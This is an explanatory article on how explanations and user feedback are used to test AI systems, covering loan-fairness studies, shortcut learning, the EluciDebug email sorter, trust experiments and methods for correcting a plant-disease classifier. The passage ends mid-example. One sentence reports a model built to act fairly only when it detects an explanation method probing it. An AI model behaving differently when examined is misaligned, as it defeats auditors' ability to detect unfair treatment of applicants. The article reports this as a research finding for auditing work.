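# User feedback and explanations in the testing of AI systems

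## How explanations and user feedback enter the testing of an AI system

Developers usually test an AI system by running it on examples whose answers they already know and counting how many it gets right. Explanations and user feedback bring other people into that test. An explanation is information for a person about why a system produced an output. Feedback is whatever the person sends back, from a thumbs-down to a formal appeal. If the feedback changes the system or the decision, the exchange is a feedback loop. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to explanatory debugging, a 2010 framework in which users read a model's reasons and corrected them. Laws such as the EU AI Act have since made parts of it a legal requirement. In this setting, a tester is anyone who examines a system to find faults, which can include a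 loan officer or a refused applicant as well as a developer.

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) ran the whole loop on a loan model. They trained the model on 70,000 records from a public set of loan applications. Each record had 49 features, which are the pieces of input a model uses, such as income or age. The team then recruited 58 people with no background in AI as testers.

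Each tester saw the model's prediction that the lender should accept or reject an application, along with an explanation showing the weight of each feature in the model. Testers who thought the decision was unfair could mark it as unfair and could also correct the reason by raising or lowering the weights. The researchers then changed the model. In one version, they reversed the outcome of every application that a tester had called unfair, added these applications to the training data and retrained the model. They retested the changed model on 30,000 applications not used in training, measuring accuracy again along with seven fairness metrics, which compare how a system treats groups or similar individuals.

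The testers addressed things that a standard audit would not have examined. Most of them (39 people) changed the weight of car ownership, cutting it by 63% on average. Gender came second, with 28 people. The team's group comparisons covered only gender, marital status and age, so they alone would have given no one a reason to ask about car ownership.

A feedback loop can also change a decision without changing the model. For example, a bank may tell an applicant why it refused a loan, hear the applicant's objection and then grant the loan. The applicant is better off, but if the model was at fault, the fault will still be there for the next applicant.

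### What accuracy and averages miss

The standard check on a model is its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that developers keep back from training. Held-out data normally come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks, so a model can score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on the task. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give some well-known examples: an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers which differed between hospitals.

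Accuracy can be very high in such cases. In some experiments, Delzer and Bender built image sets in which a shortcut matched the correct answer 98% of the time in both the training and validation data. A classifier that followed only the shortcut would therefore score 98% in validation. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) recounts how Liu and colleagues detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of a collection of recordings.

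Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026), in *PaMIR*, audited public datasets on credit default and found the same problem in a set of US small-business loans. When the recorded length of the loan in months was a multiple of 12, 3.6% of borrowers defaulted, compared with 87.7% when it was not. Loans that ran their full course have a length in whole years, so the recorded length reveals the outcome. A model trained on it would do well on held-out records but badly at a bank, because a new applicant's loan has no outcome yet for the length to reveal.

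A model can do well on average and still treat one group badly. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes work by Babaei and colleagues on US mortgage applications, in which race seemed to have little influence across the full sample but a strong influence among applications for large loans. An explanation averaged over all applications would have hidden this, as would an average accuracy. To find such a problem, the tester has to think of the right segment and check it separately.

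Failing to test models for discriminatory effects can be expensive. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to a $2.5 million settlement, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest had used models to help decide eligibility, loan terms and pricing, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). One allegation, according to the National Law Review, was that the company failed to assess its models for discriminatory effects.

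### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its part in one output. For a refused loan, the scores might rank salary first, job second and age third. LIME, a widely used method, gets its scores by making many altered copies of the application, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple model to the results. SHAP, another common method, divides the output among the features. A loan officer might see a bar chart showing that a good salary raised the output and a short employment history lowered it. For images, the usual form is a heat map, which colours the regions that mattered most. On the horse photographs, a bright patch over the copyright tag would show a tester that the model was relying on the tag.

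These scores are estimates and can mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that small changes to an input can produce different LIME explanations for the same prediction. It also describes an experiment in which researchers built a model that behaved fairly only when it detected that an explanation method was probing it.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output, such as "If you had asked for $9,000 instead of $14,000, we would have lent you the money." Testers can use the same idea to look for discrimination. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) describes a loan model trained on data in which 31% of men and 11% of women were granted loans. The researchers searched for two applicants who were identical in every feature except sex but received different recommendations. They found such a pair, which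 shows that changing only an applicant's sex could change the model's recommendation.

The small-business loans show why the choice between these two kinds of explanation matters. Feature attribution would probably rank the length of the loan near the top, and a credit officer would see nothing odd in that, because lenders care about the length of a loan. The fault is in how the model uses the length. A counterfactual could expose this by showing that the model treats a loan of 83 months as hopeless and one of 84 months as safe, which nobody in lending would accept.

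Language models offer a third kind of explanation, reasoning written in ordinary sentences. Asked about an application, a model might write that it recommends approval because the applicant's income comfortably covers the instalments. This kind of explanation is the easiest to read but perhaps the hardest to check, because the model also generates the reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) warns that training on written reasoning may make it look better without revealing more of the model's actual computation. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives evidence that bad reasoning reads much like good reasoning. When researchers gave language models a graduate economics exam and added misleading details to some of the questions, accuracy fell sharply but the coherence of the explanations barely changed.

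### Faithful and actionable explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. It is actionable if a reader can learn from it which step would correct the system or change the decision. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), a study of which explanations people prefer, includes a scenario about Cora, an invented applicant whom a bank has refused a loan of $14,318. The bank could tell her that it would have refused even $1,397, because she is 57. If this is exactly how the model works, the explanation is faithful. But it doesn't give Cora recourse, meaning steps a person can take to get a better decision in future, assuming the present one is correct, because she can't become younger. The same explanation is very useful for contestability, meaning her ability to argue that the decision was wrong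 and have it reversed. It would also be useful to an auditor. Whether an explanation is actionable therefore depends on who is reading it and what they are able to do.

An explanation that is clear but misrepresents the model is more dangerous than one that is accurate but unclear. For example, a rejected applicant might be told, "Raise your income by $2,000 and apply again." If the model does not use income, the applicant could spend a year following this advice for nothing. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, ask for a precise statement of the action and evidence that somebody has tried it and it worked, which would guard against this problem. They also treat faithfulness and understandability as separate properties, since an accurate explanation may still be useless to its reader.

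### Kinds of feedback and kinds of tester

Feedback varies greatly in how much information it carries. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms, including star ratings, labels and edits to the explanation itself. It singles out the case where an expert accepts the model's output but objects that "this is not the right reason for it". Appeals and reports of harm usually arrive after release, from people outside the development team.

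| Feedback | Example from lending | What the developer learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | A loan officer clicks "unhelpful" | Something displeased the reader |
| Corrected answer | "You should have accepted this one" | Which case is wrong, but not why |
| Corrected reason | "Refuse, but car ownership shouldn't count" | Which feature the model misuses |
| Report of harm | An adviser writes that several immigrant clients got worse rates | A possible pattern, with its consequences |
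| Appeal | A refused applicant sends proof of income and asks for a new decision | A disputed case, with evidence and a demand for an answer |

Developers can feed ratings, corrected answers and corrected reasons into retraining more or less directly, but someone has to read and investigate a report of harm or an appeal. People also have to know that there is something to complain about before they can send one, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) points out that they may not even know an AI system is involved.

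Different testers need different explanations. Developers want to locate the fault, and can then change the data or the model. Domain experts, such as credit analysts, can judge whether a reason makes sense. Their knowledge is hard to automate, as the *PaMIR* audit shows. Liashkov and colleagues first used a statistical rule that dropped any column that predicted default suspiciously well by itself. On the loan book of the lender Bondora, that rule would have caught only one of 31 columns that recorded events after the loan's outcome, and the other 30 together predicted default perfectly. They replaced the rule with a question that any experienced lender could answer, which was whether the bank could have known the information when it scored the application.

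Users work with the system's outputs, like a loan officer with a customer at the desk. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes their needs from those of affected people, such as loan applicants. Users need to decide quickly whether to accept or override a particular output, while affected people want to know why they got a particular outcome and what could change it. Affected people usually have no access to the model. One person can fill several of these roles.

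Researchers have not settled which explanations suit which readers. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, recommend counterfactuals for people who use a system's outputs and for those affected by its decisions, because counterfactuals clearly link inputs to alternatives. Yet when *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared explanations of loan decisions, counterfactuals tended to lower participants' understanding of the interface. I'd be wary of any rule that matches explanations to types of reader without testing it first.

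### Three questions for any feedback loop

A feedback loop can fail if it does not expose the fault, if the person cannot act on the explanation, or if the action does not improve the system.

More explanation does not guarantee that people will recognize an unfair model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a study in which people saw an unfair model with varying amounts of information about it. The share who rated it fair was highest in the two groups that received the most explanation. In the group with the fullest information, people had followed the model in 89% of their mistakes, compared with 75% in the other groups.

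The loan study did reasonably well on the second question because testers could mark a decision as unfair and adjust the feature weights, although they could not reverse the decision themselves. In the first round, they could not see the effect of their feedback. Taka and colleagues fixed this in a second round with 66 new people and a newly trained model. In that round, the model retrained after each correction, the screen showed the new accuracy and fairness figures, and testers could undo their changes.

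The results for the third question were mixed. One metric is the acceptance rate of the least favoured group divided by that of the most favoured, so 1 means equal rates. In the first round, adding all the decisions that testers had called unfair raised this ratio slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender and from 0.46 to 0.47 for age, while accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. In the second round, retraining on all the decisions that testers had marked unfair, together with their new weights, lowered the ratio from 0.85 to 0.78 for gender and from 0.68 to 0.53 for age, and accuracy also fell.

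The set-up, which gave each person only 20 minutes, may explain some of this. The testers may also have been aiming for a different kind of fairness. When asked beforehand what fairness meant, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, and 25 chose avoiding disproportionate disadvantage to protected groups. The researchers therefore also measured how often a prediction stayed the same when they changed an applicant's gender, age or marital status. The corrections made almost no difference on that measure.

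## An email sorter that users corrected through its explanations

Most email programs let a user correct a misfiled message by moving it to the right folder. The program can then learn where the message belongs, but it isn't given the reason. Suppose Alice moves a message about hockey from her colleague Bob into her sports folder because hockey is a sport. A program that learns only from filed messages might instead start putting everything from Bob under sports, and Alice would have to file many more messages before it stopped.

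Alice is an example from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built an email sorter called EluciDebug so that people like her could directly correct the program's reasons for sorting an email. EluciDebug applies explanatory debugging, the framework from 2010. It shows which words it uses and how much each one counts, and users can change the words and weights in the same display. Researchers now use the term explanatory interactive learning (XIL) for training in which people correct a model's explanations as well as its answers.

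### How the sorter weighs words

EluciDebug looks like an ordinary email program with a few extra panels. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest methods of sorting text. For each folder, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of all the messages filed so far by the probability of each known word in the new message, given that folder. It then chooses the folder with the highest result. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence and ignores order and context.

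The classifier estimates the probability of a word from counts:

probability of a word in a folder = (prior count of the word + times the word occurs in the folder) ÷ (sum of all prior counts + all word occurrences in the folder)

The prior count, also called a smoothing term, is normally 1, as if each word had been seen one extra time. Without it, a word that had never appeared in the hockey folder would have a probability of zero there. The classifier multiplies the probabilities, so that one word would rule out hockey for any message containing it.

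When a user opens a message, one panel explains the prediction with a cloud of the words in the message that the classifier uses. Each word's colour shows which topic it points to, and its size shows how strongly. Below the cloud are a bar chart of folder sizes and the classifier's confidence. A second panel, "Important words", lists every word the classifier uses, whether or not it occurs in the open message. Each word has one bar per folder, and the bar's height shows how likely the word is to appear in that folder. For example, the hockey bar for "canadian" is about twice as high as its baseball bar, while the two bars for "player" are about equal. Users can add words to this panel, remove them, or drag the bars up and down.

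### What dragging a bar does

Dragging a word's bar upwards raises its prior count for that folder. For example, suppose a hockey folder has 100 word occurrences and a vocabulary of 10 words, each with a prior count of 1. If "overtime" has occurred twice, its probability is (1 + 2) ÷ (10 + 100), which is 3/110 or about 2.7%. If the user drags the bar to raise the prior count from 1 to 10, the numerator becomes 12. The sum of the prior counts also grows by 9, so the denominator becomes 119 and the probability rises to 12/119, or about 10.1%.

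Suppose "overtime" has also occurred twice in a baseball folder of the same size, perhaps in a complaint about work. Before the correction, the word had a probability of 3/110 in both folders, so it did not help the classifier choose between them. After the correction, it is 3.7 times as likely under hockey as under baseball. If it is the only known word in a message, the probability that the message belongs in the hockey folder rises from 50% to 79%. The user knew that baseball has extra innings rather than overtime, which the classifier had not learned from the few messages already filed.

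The correction also affects words that the user didn't change. The probability of a word that had occurred 20 times in the hockey folder drops from 21/110 (19.1%) to 21/119 (17.6%), because the probabilities within a folder have to add up to 1.

A fixed prior count loses influence as the user files more messages. Suppose the hockey folder grows to 1,000 word occurrences, 20 of them "overtime". With a prior count of 10, the word's probability would be 30/1,019, or 2.9%, compared with 2.1% without any correction. The user's correction would have lost almost all its effect, though nothing in the new data contradicted it. Kulesza and colleagues therefore made the program recalculate the prior counts whenever the user files a message, so that they stay in the same proportion to the real counts. In this example, the prior count for "overtime" would rise to 100 and the probability would stay at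 12/119. A mistaken correction also keeps its relative weight, however many messages the user files afterwards.

### Seven principles and the tensions between them

Kulesza and colleagues built the prototype around seven principles. The first three concern the explanation and the other four concern the correction:

- Be sound: everything in the explanation should be true of the model. This is close to what "faithful" means.
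- Be complete: the explanation should leave out nothing that the model uses.
- Don't overwhelm: people should still be able to follow it.
- Be actionable: users should be able to make the correction in the explanation itself.
- Be reversible: users should be able to undo a correction.
- Always honour feedback: a correction should have an effect, and later data should not wash it out.
- Show small changes: users should see what each correction did.

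Completeness and soundness both conflict with the third principle. If a model uses 10,000 words, a display of the ten most influential ones is readable but incomplete. Explaining a neural network as though it were a short decision tree is also readable, but it describes a different model. Kulesza and colleagues avoided this conflict by making the model smaller. EluciDebug starts with only the ten words whose presence reveals most about the folder, so a complete list fits on the screen. In their tests, going from 10 words to 50 didn't improve the sorting. The experiment later showed that using every word could improve it, so keeping the explanation readable sacrificed some accuracy.

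Actionability and completeness also conflict. A user who sees a wrong prediction will look first at the word cloud for that message, and the obvious design would let them resize the words there. But the cloud contains only that message's words, so it could not replace the full list. In the prototype, users could adjust only the full list, so they had to spot the problem in one panel and fix it in another.

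Acting on all feedback is risky because users can make a classifier worse. EluciDebug therefore lets users undo as many changes as they like. To help them notice when a change has made things worse, it marks every increase in a number with a green arrow and every decrease with a red one, and puts a grey background behind messages whose predicted folder has just changed.

### Thirty minutes of hockey and baseball

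To test the prototype, Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. They gave 40 of them EluciDebug and the other 37 a version without explanations or word controls, which users could correct only by filing messages. Both groups started with five filed messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unfiled ones, all from old internet discussion groups. Participants had 30 minutes to make the sorter's predictions as accurate as possible.

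The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of messages in a folder that belong there) with recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier put there).

| Average result | EluciDebug | Filing only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages filed | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words as features | 0.87 | 0.94 |
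| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with EluciDebug added about 34 words on average, removed 8 and adjusted the weights of 18. They removed more than seven of the ten words the program started with. Each of their actions improved the F1 score about twice as much as an action in the other group, and they did not report that the task took more work.

The third row of the table shows the results after the experiment, when the researchers retrained everyone's classifier with every word in the filed messages as a feature. The people who had only filed messages now scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. This comparison ignored the word corrections and used only the filed messages, and that group had filed four times as many. For the same number of actions, the filing group never did better. But testers are usually short of time, and in the same half hour plain filing had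 produced the training data for the best classifier in the study.

In the EluciDebug column, training on these people's own 47 filed messages, with all words as features and no word corrections, gave 0.87, while their hand-tuned word lists gave 0.85. The difference is small, but it suggests that much of the benefit of the word corrections came from making up for a very short word list. Correcting words may also have distracted people from filing. Three people with EluciDebug filed no messages, while the least active person in the other group filed 56.

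Understanding scores were 52% higher with EluciDebug. To measure understanding, the researchers showed people three short messages about swimming and tennis, said that a classifier had learned from these alone, and asked where it would put 12 new messages and why. They graded only the reasons. Both groups did well on obvious words. Most of the gap came from words that were unrelated to either sport but happened to occur in the training messages. The EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the other group scored 2.8. This is encouraging for testing, because a shortcut is often a feature that nobody would suspect.

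But some of this advantage came from the test itself. The EluciDebug group could see an "Important words" panel for the new messages while answering, and the other group could not. The scores therefore show that people can read such a panel correctly, but they are weaker evidence of what people had learned in the previous half hour. The bar chart of folder sizes, which was also part of the explanation, was on the screen the whole time, yet most people in both groups did not answer any question about folder size correctly.

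### Why word corrections suit a simple model

In a naive Bayes classifier, each probability belongs to one word, so the bar on the screen corresponds directly to a number in the formula. Anyone can calculate the size of a correction's effect by hand. Kulesza and colleagues chose the method because it could respond to feedback in real time and because people could understand a sound and complete explanation of it. They left open whether other models would work.

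A neural network spreads the influence of the word "overtime" over many weights, which also process other words, so a user can't correct it by changing one number. *LIMEADE* (2020) describes a method that uses extra training data instead. When a user says that a word should count for more or less, the method generates artificial examples that represent the word and retrains the model on them. A tester then has to check whether the retraining had the effect the user intended.

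Even with simple models, word corrections don't always help. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 machine-learning practitioners to improve a classifier that judged whether a text was positive or negative. The practitioners could add and remove words, and after each change they saw how the classifier's score had moved. On average, their changes did not improve the classifier on new texts. Even those who ended up with a better model saw its performance rise and fall as they worked. The researchers then simulated several such strategies on other datasets and with other learning methods, and again found no significant gain. They suspect that people fix the error they are looking at and overlook how the fix affects the classifier's other predictions.

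The amount of training data probably explains much of the disagreement with EluciDebug. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which word selection did help, when the classifier had at most 50 documents to learn from. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues compared two amounts of training data directly by running the hockey and baseball task twice, with 180 people each time. The first classifier had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate. Applying the words that people had suggested for 20 emails raised accuracy to 86.2% on average, while correct labels for the same 20 emails raised it to 83.6%. The second classifier had learned from 200 emails and was already 94.4% accurate. The suggested words raised this to 95.8% and the labels to 95.1%. The words helped less the second time because the 200 emails already contained most of what people's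 knowledge of sport could add.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that explanations lead to better corrections. Half the people saw which words the classifier relied on and half did not, but the accuracy gains from the two groups' corrections were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Anyone who follows sport can name hockey words without help, so this result is not very surprising. An explanation should matter more when a word that no one would guess causes the classifier's mistake, but the test emails offered little chance to test this.

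### Explanations without a way to respond

Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who couldn't correct what they saw. Smith-Renner and colleagues designed their experiments partly to test this. They asked people to imagine sorting their boss's inbox by sport and to judge whether the classifier was worth using. Some saw the three most influential words highlighted in each email, and some saw only the prediction. Within each group, a third could give no feedback, a third could confirm or correct the predicted sport, and a third could name three words that the classifier should use. The researchers did not update the classifier while people used it, so any difference in mood came from the explanations and the chance to respond, not from better predictions.

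With the weak classifier, explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use the system. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effect on all three. People who got explanations but could not give feedback were therefore worst off. The experiment did not show that this combination does harm beyond the two separate effects, and the comments suggest that people mainly disliked how bad the classifier was, which the explanations had made obvious. The highlighting method may be one reason for the frustration. It picked the words that best separated the two sports, even if they pointed to the sport that the classifier had rejected, so an email labelled "hockey" could have a baseball word highlighted.

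With the strong classifier, neither explanations nor feedback had a significant effect on frustration. But people who had to name useful words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who were not asked for feedback. This was presumably because they had to make detailed corrections without being able to see what needed correcting.

The more worrying result for testing is that many people expected the classifier to correct itself without feedback. The researchers showed them an email that the weak classifier had got wrong and asked how it would label the email now. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would get the email right. Some wrote that such programs learn from their mistakes or improve with use. Of these 60 people, only 13% pointed out that the classifier had had nothing to learn from. People who believe that a system corrects itself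 have little reason to report a fault. The researchers advise designers to say plainly what happens to feedback and, where users can't give any, to make sure they don't think they are giving it.

### What correcting errors does to trust

In the inbox study, the chance to correct a weak classifier made people trust it more. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found the opposite. They showed 153 people photographs with boxes around human faces, presented as the output of a face-detection system. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and put errors in 18 of the 90 images, some with a box around an object and others with a face left out. One group only marked each image as right or wrong. The other also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and believed that the system learned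 from this after every 30 images.

The people who corrected the boxes thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, although both groups saw the same number of errors. It made no difference whether the errors became rarer or more common over the three rounds. The researchers had expected people to reward a system that improved in response to their work. Their explanation is that correcting an error takes effort and makes the error memorable, while a correct image needs only a click.

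However, these groups differed in two ways, because the people who edited boxes also believed that the system was learning. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated these two factors in the first of three new experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They took two of the original groups and added one that edited boxes without expecting an update and another that expected an update without editing. The four groups had 107 people in total, and accuracy was 80% in every round. Believing that the system was learning had no measurable effect, but people who edited boxes were more inclined to say that the system had got worse.

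The researchers conclude that people who correct objective errors lose trust, but the new experiment only partly supports this. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, and the difference in estimated accuracy just missed the usual threshold. The 2020 study did find a clear drop in trust, but the new experiment reused some of that study's data, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

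The other two experiments switched to a task in which the corrections were partly a matter of opinion. A naive Bayes classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had most influenced each decision. The researchers had altered it to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence for history, so that people would have something to correct. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the five words, and some also replaced the words with a better list. Each passage had a definite subject, but people could reasonably disagree about which five words best showed it.

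This time, people who gave more detailed feedback did not trust the system less or think it less accurate. This held for both the 144 online workers in the second experiment and the 94 students in the third. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing words makes people feel they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking, whereas redrawing a box feels like correcting its mistakes. That would fit the inbox study, where people also named words. But the researchers never varied the subjectivity of the task alone. The textbook sorter also showed its reasons and the face detector did not, which could explain the difference just as well.

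In all three experiments, people misjudged how the system was changing. Its accuracy stayed at 80%, and their corrections had no effect. People looking at faces thought the system was getting worse, while people reading textbook passages thought it was getting better, including those who had given no feedback. A developer who asks testers whether their corrections have worked may therefore get a confident but wrong answer. The developer has to measure the change on held-out data, and the testers need to see the result.

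### Whether the order of errors matters

The outputs testers see first might affect how they judge later ones. Nourani, Roy and colleagues studied this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), using a tool that searched cooking videos for actions such as washing a carrot in the sink. People used the tool to check whether the cooks were following a list of kitchen rules. The researchers wrote some rules that showed the tool's strengths and others that showed its weaknesses, and varied which kind came first.

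People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, although they formed a more accurate picture of what it could do. People who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated the tool. If the same thing happened in a feedback loop, the corrections a developer received would depend partly on the order in which testers saw the examples. A tester who saw the tool do well at first might overlook later faults.

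People in the kitchen task chose which videos to look at but could not correct the tool, so the task was not a feedback loop. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) therefore ran two larger studies, with 713 people in all, that came closer to XIL (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*). They told people that a classifier had found a face in each of a series of blurred photographs and that a box showed the region it had relied on. People had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. As in the face studies, no classifier had produced the boxes.

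In the first study, 359 people judged 40 images each, and the box was correct in 60% of them. Most of the errors came in the first half for one group and in the second half for another, while a third group saw them evenly spread. The three groups' corrections were almost equally good, with people's boxes covering on average 76%, 76% and 75% of the true face area. The only clear effect of order was on wrong boxes in difficult images, where seeing many errors early made people slightly more careful. They kept 19% of the wrong box's area, compared with 24% in the other two groups.

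The second study tested whether people's impression of a classifier carries over after an update. In the first session, 354 people worked with a classifier that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They then waited five seconds for a supposed update and did a second session, which was the same for everyone. In that session, the three groups agreed with the classifier about equally often, and their corrections were equally good, covering 78% of the face on average. The order did not affect how much people said they trusted the classifier in either study.

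A larger weakness in the same data is that the feedback was least accurate where correction was needed. In both studies, people's final boxes covered at least 80% of the face when the original box was right, but only 69% when it was wrong. People also did much worse on difficult images than on easy ones, 62% against 88% in the first study. The six-second limit and heavy blurring must have contributed, and a radiologist with time to study a scan might do far better. But everyone knows what a face looks like, whereas a tester looking for a shortcut may not know which region is right.

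Pesenti and colleagues found little sign that testers' impressions carried over from one version of a model to the next. It therefore seems reasonable to keep the same testers after an update, as long as somebody tells them that the model has changed. If impressions did carry over, the developer would need new testers for every update, which could be expensive. If the order of examples mattered within a session, the developer could shuffle them at no cost.

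## A plant-disease classifier retrained on a scientist's corrections

Plant scientists could use software that recognises Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet, from images, ideally before any spots appear. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network that seemed to do this almost perfectly, but it was relying on the gel under the leaves. A neural network has no bars that a user could drag to correct it, as EluciDebug does, so the researchers had to retrain it on a plant scientist's corrections.

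### How the gel gave the answer away

The team cut discs two centimetres wide from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on a nutrient gel and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. They used a hyperspectral camera, which records many narrow bands of light, including some that people can't see. The dataset had 2,410 images, 1,906 of them from infected plants.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves. On these data, a program that labelled every leaf infected would have an ordinary accuracy of 79% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The network scored 99%, and a second network trained on ordinary colour images of the same discs scored 89%.

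The test was fairly careful, because all the images of each disc went into the same set, either training or test. The network therefore could not score well by recognising a disc from the training set. But the discs in both sets all lay on gel.

The 99% looked suspicious because about half of the infected samples had no visible spots. The researchers made heat maps with Grad-CAM and sorted them into groups to find what the network usually relied on. The maps highlighted the leaf in images of healthy samples but the gel in images of infected ones, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The team also compared the light reflected by the gel and found that it differed between healthy and infected samples. This was valuable independent evidence that the gel revealed which leaves were infected, because a heat map is only an estimate.

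### Correcting a model with altered copies

Schramowski and colleagues describe two ways of teaching a model to ignore a region. The first is CAIPI, which comes from Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, the paper that proposed XIL as a general framework. (CAIPI gets its explanations from LIME, and caipirinhas contain limes.) It extends active learning, in which a model asks a person to label the examples that would teach it most. CAIPI works as follows:

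1. Train the model on the labelled examples.
2. Pick an unlabelled example, typically one the model is unsure about.
3. Show the user the example, the model's answer and the explanation.
4. If the answer is wrong, the user corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the user marks those parts.
5. For each marked part, make several copies of the example with that part altered and the label unchanged. The new content can be random, a different value or something taken from another example of the same class.
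6. Add the example and its copies to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

The altered copies are called counterexamples. For a horse photograph with a copyright tag, they would show the same horse with random pixels in place of the tag, all still labelled "horse". Because the label stays the same when the tag is replaced, the tag becomes less useful for predicting the label. If a user marks three parts of an image and the method makes five copies for each, one correction adds 15 counterexamples.

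Because CAIPI changes only the data, it works with any kind of model. But someone has to know how to alter the marked part without changing the correct label. When the model's answer is wrong, the user gives only the correct label, and the explanation is not used.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on 70,000 small pictures of clothes. They put a grey square in one corner of every picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the square indicated the type of garment, while in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, the network was right on 48% of the test pictures. One counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. Going from three to five added less than a percentage point. Accuracy on the training pictures fell from 98% to 92%, because the shade no longer indicated the garment in all of them. The method can take a lot of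 computation, since even one counterexample per picture doubles the training set.

### Penalising the wrong reason

The second method leaves the data alone and changes what the training rewards. It comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross and colleagues added a term for wrong reasons:

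L = − Σ y(n,k) · log p(n,k) + λ₁ · Σ [A(n,d) · g(n,d)]² + λ₂ · Σ θ(i)²

Here n stands for an example, k for a possible answer, d for a feature such as a pixel, and i for one of the network's weights. Each sum runs over all values of its index.

- **Right answers.** y(n,k) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, and p(n,k) is the probability that the model gives to answer k. This term is small when the model gives the correct answers a high probability.
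- **Right reasons.** A(n,d) is the user's correction, called a mask. It is 1 if feature d should not matter in example n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient g(n,d) measures how fast the model's output changes when feature d changes slightly. More exactly, it is the derivative, with respect to that feature, of the sum of log p(n,k) over all answers. Multiplying by the mask leaves only the features that shouldn't matter, and squaring makes a change in either direction count.
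- **Small weights.** θ(i) is a weight in the network. This standard term discourages extreme weights.

λ₁ sets how heavily wrong reasons are penalized. The usual method of trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data is risky here, because that data may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a penalty that was far too strong reduced the model to guessing.

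It makes sense to penalise wrong reasons rather than reward right ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be. The gradient can rightly be close to zero when the model is sure of its answer. Schramowski and colleagues add that a scientist may know which evidence is irrelevant without knowing which is relevant. For example, a plant scientist can rule out the gel without being able to say where a symptomless infection would show.

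Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the square's brightness was 255 minus 25 times the digit, so a 7 always had a square of brightness 80. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images, where the brightness was random. With the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. On the pictures of clothes, the penalty did as well as three counterexamples per picture, with an accuracy of 85%.

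For the leaves, Schramowski and colleagues applied the penalty to gradients in the network's last convolutional layer instead of to individual pixels. This layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, represents larger parts of the image. They also weighted the classes to make up for the shortage of healthy leaves.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a program judges leaves from two readings, one of the spots and one of the gel:

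score = a × spots + b × gel

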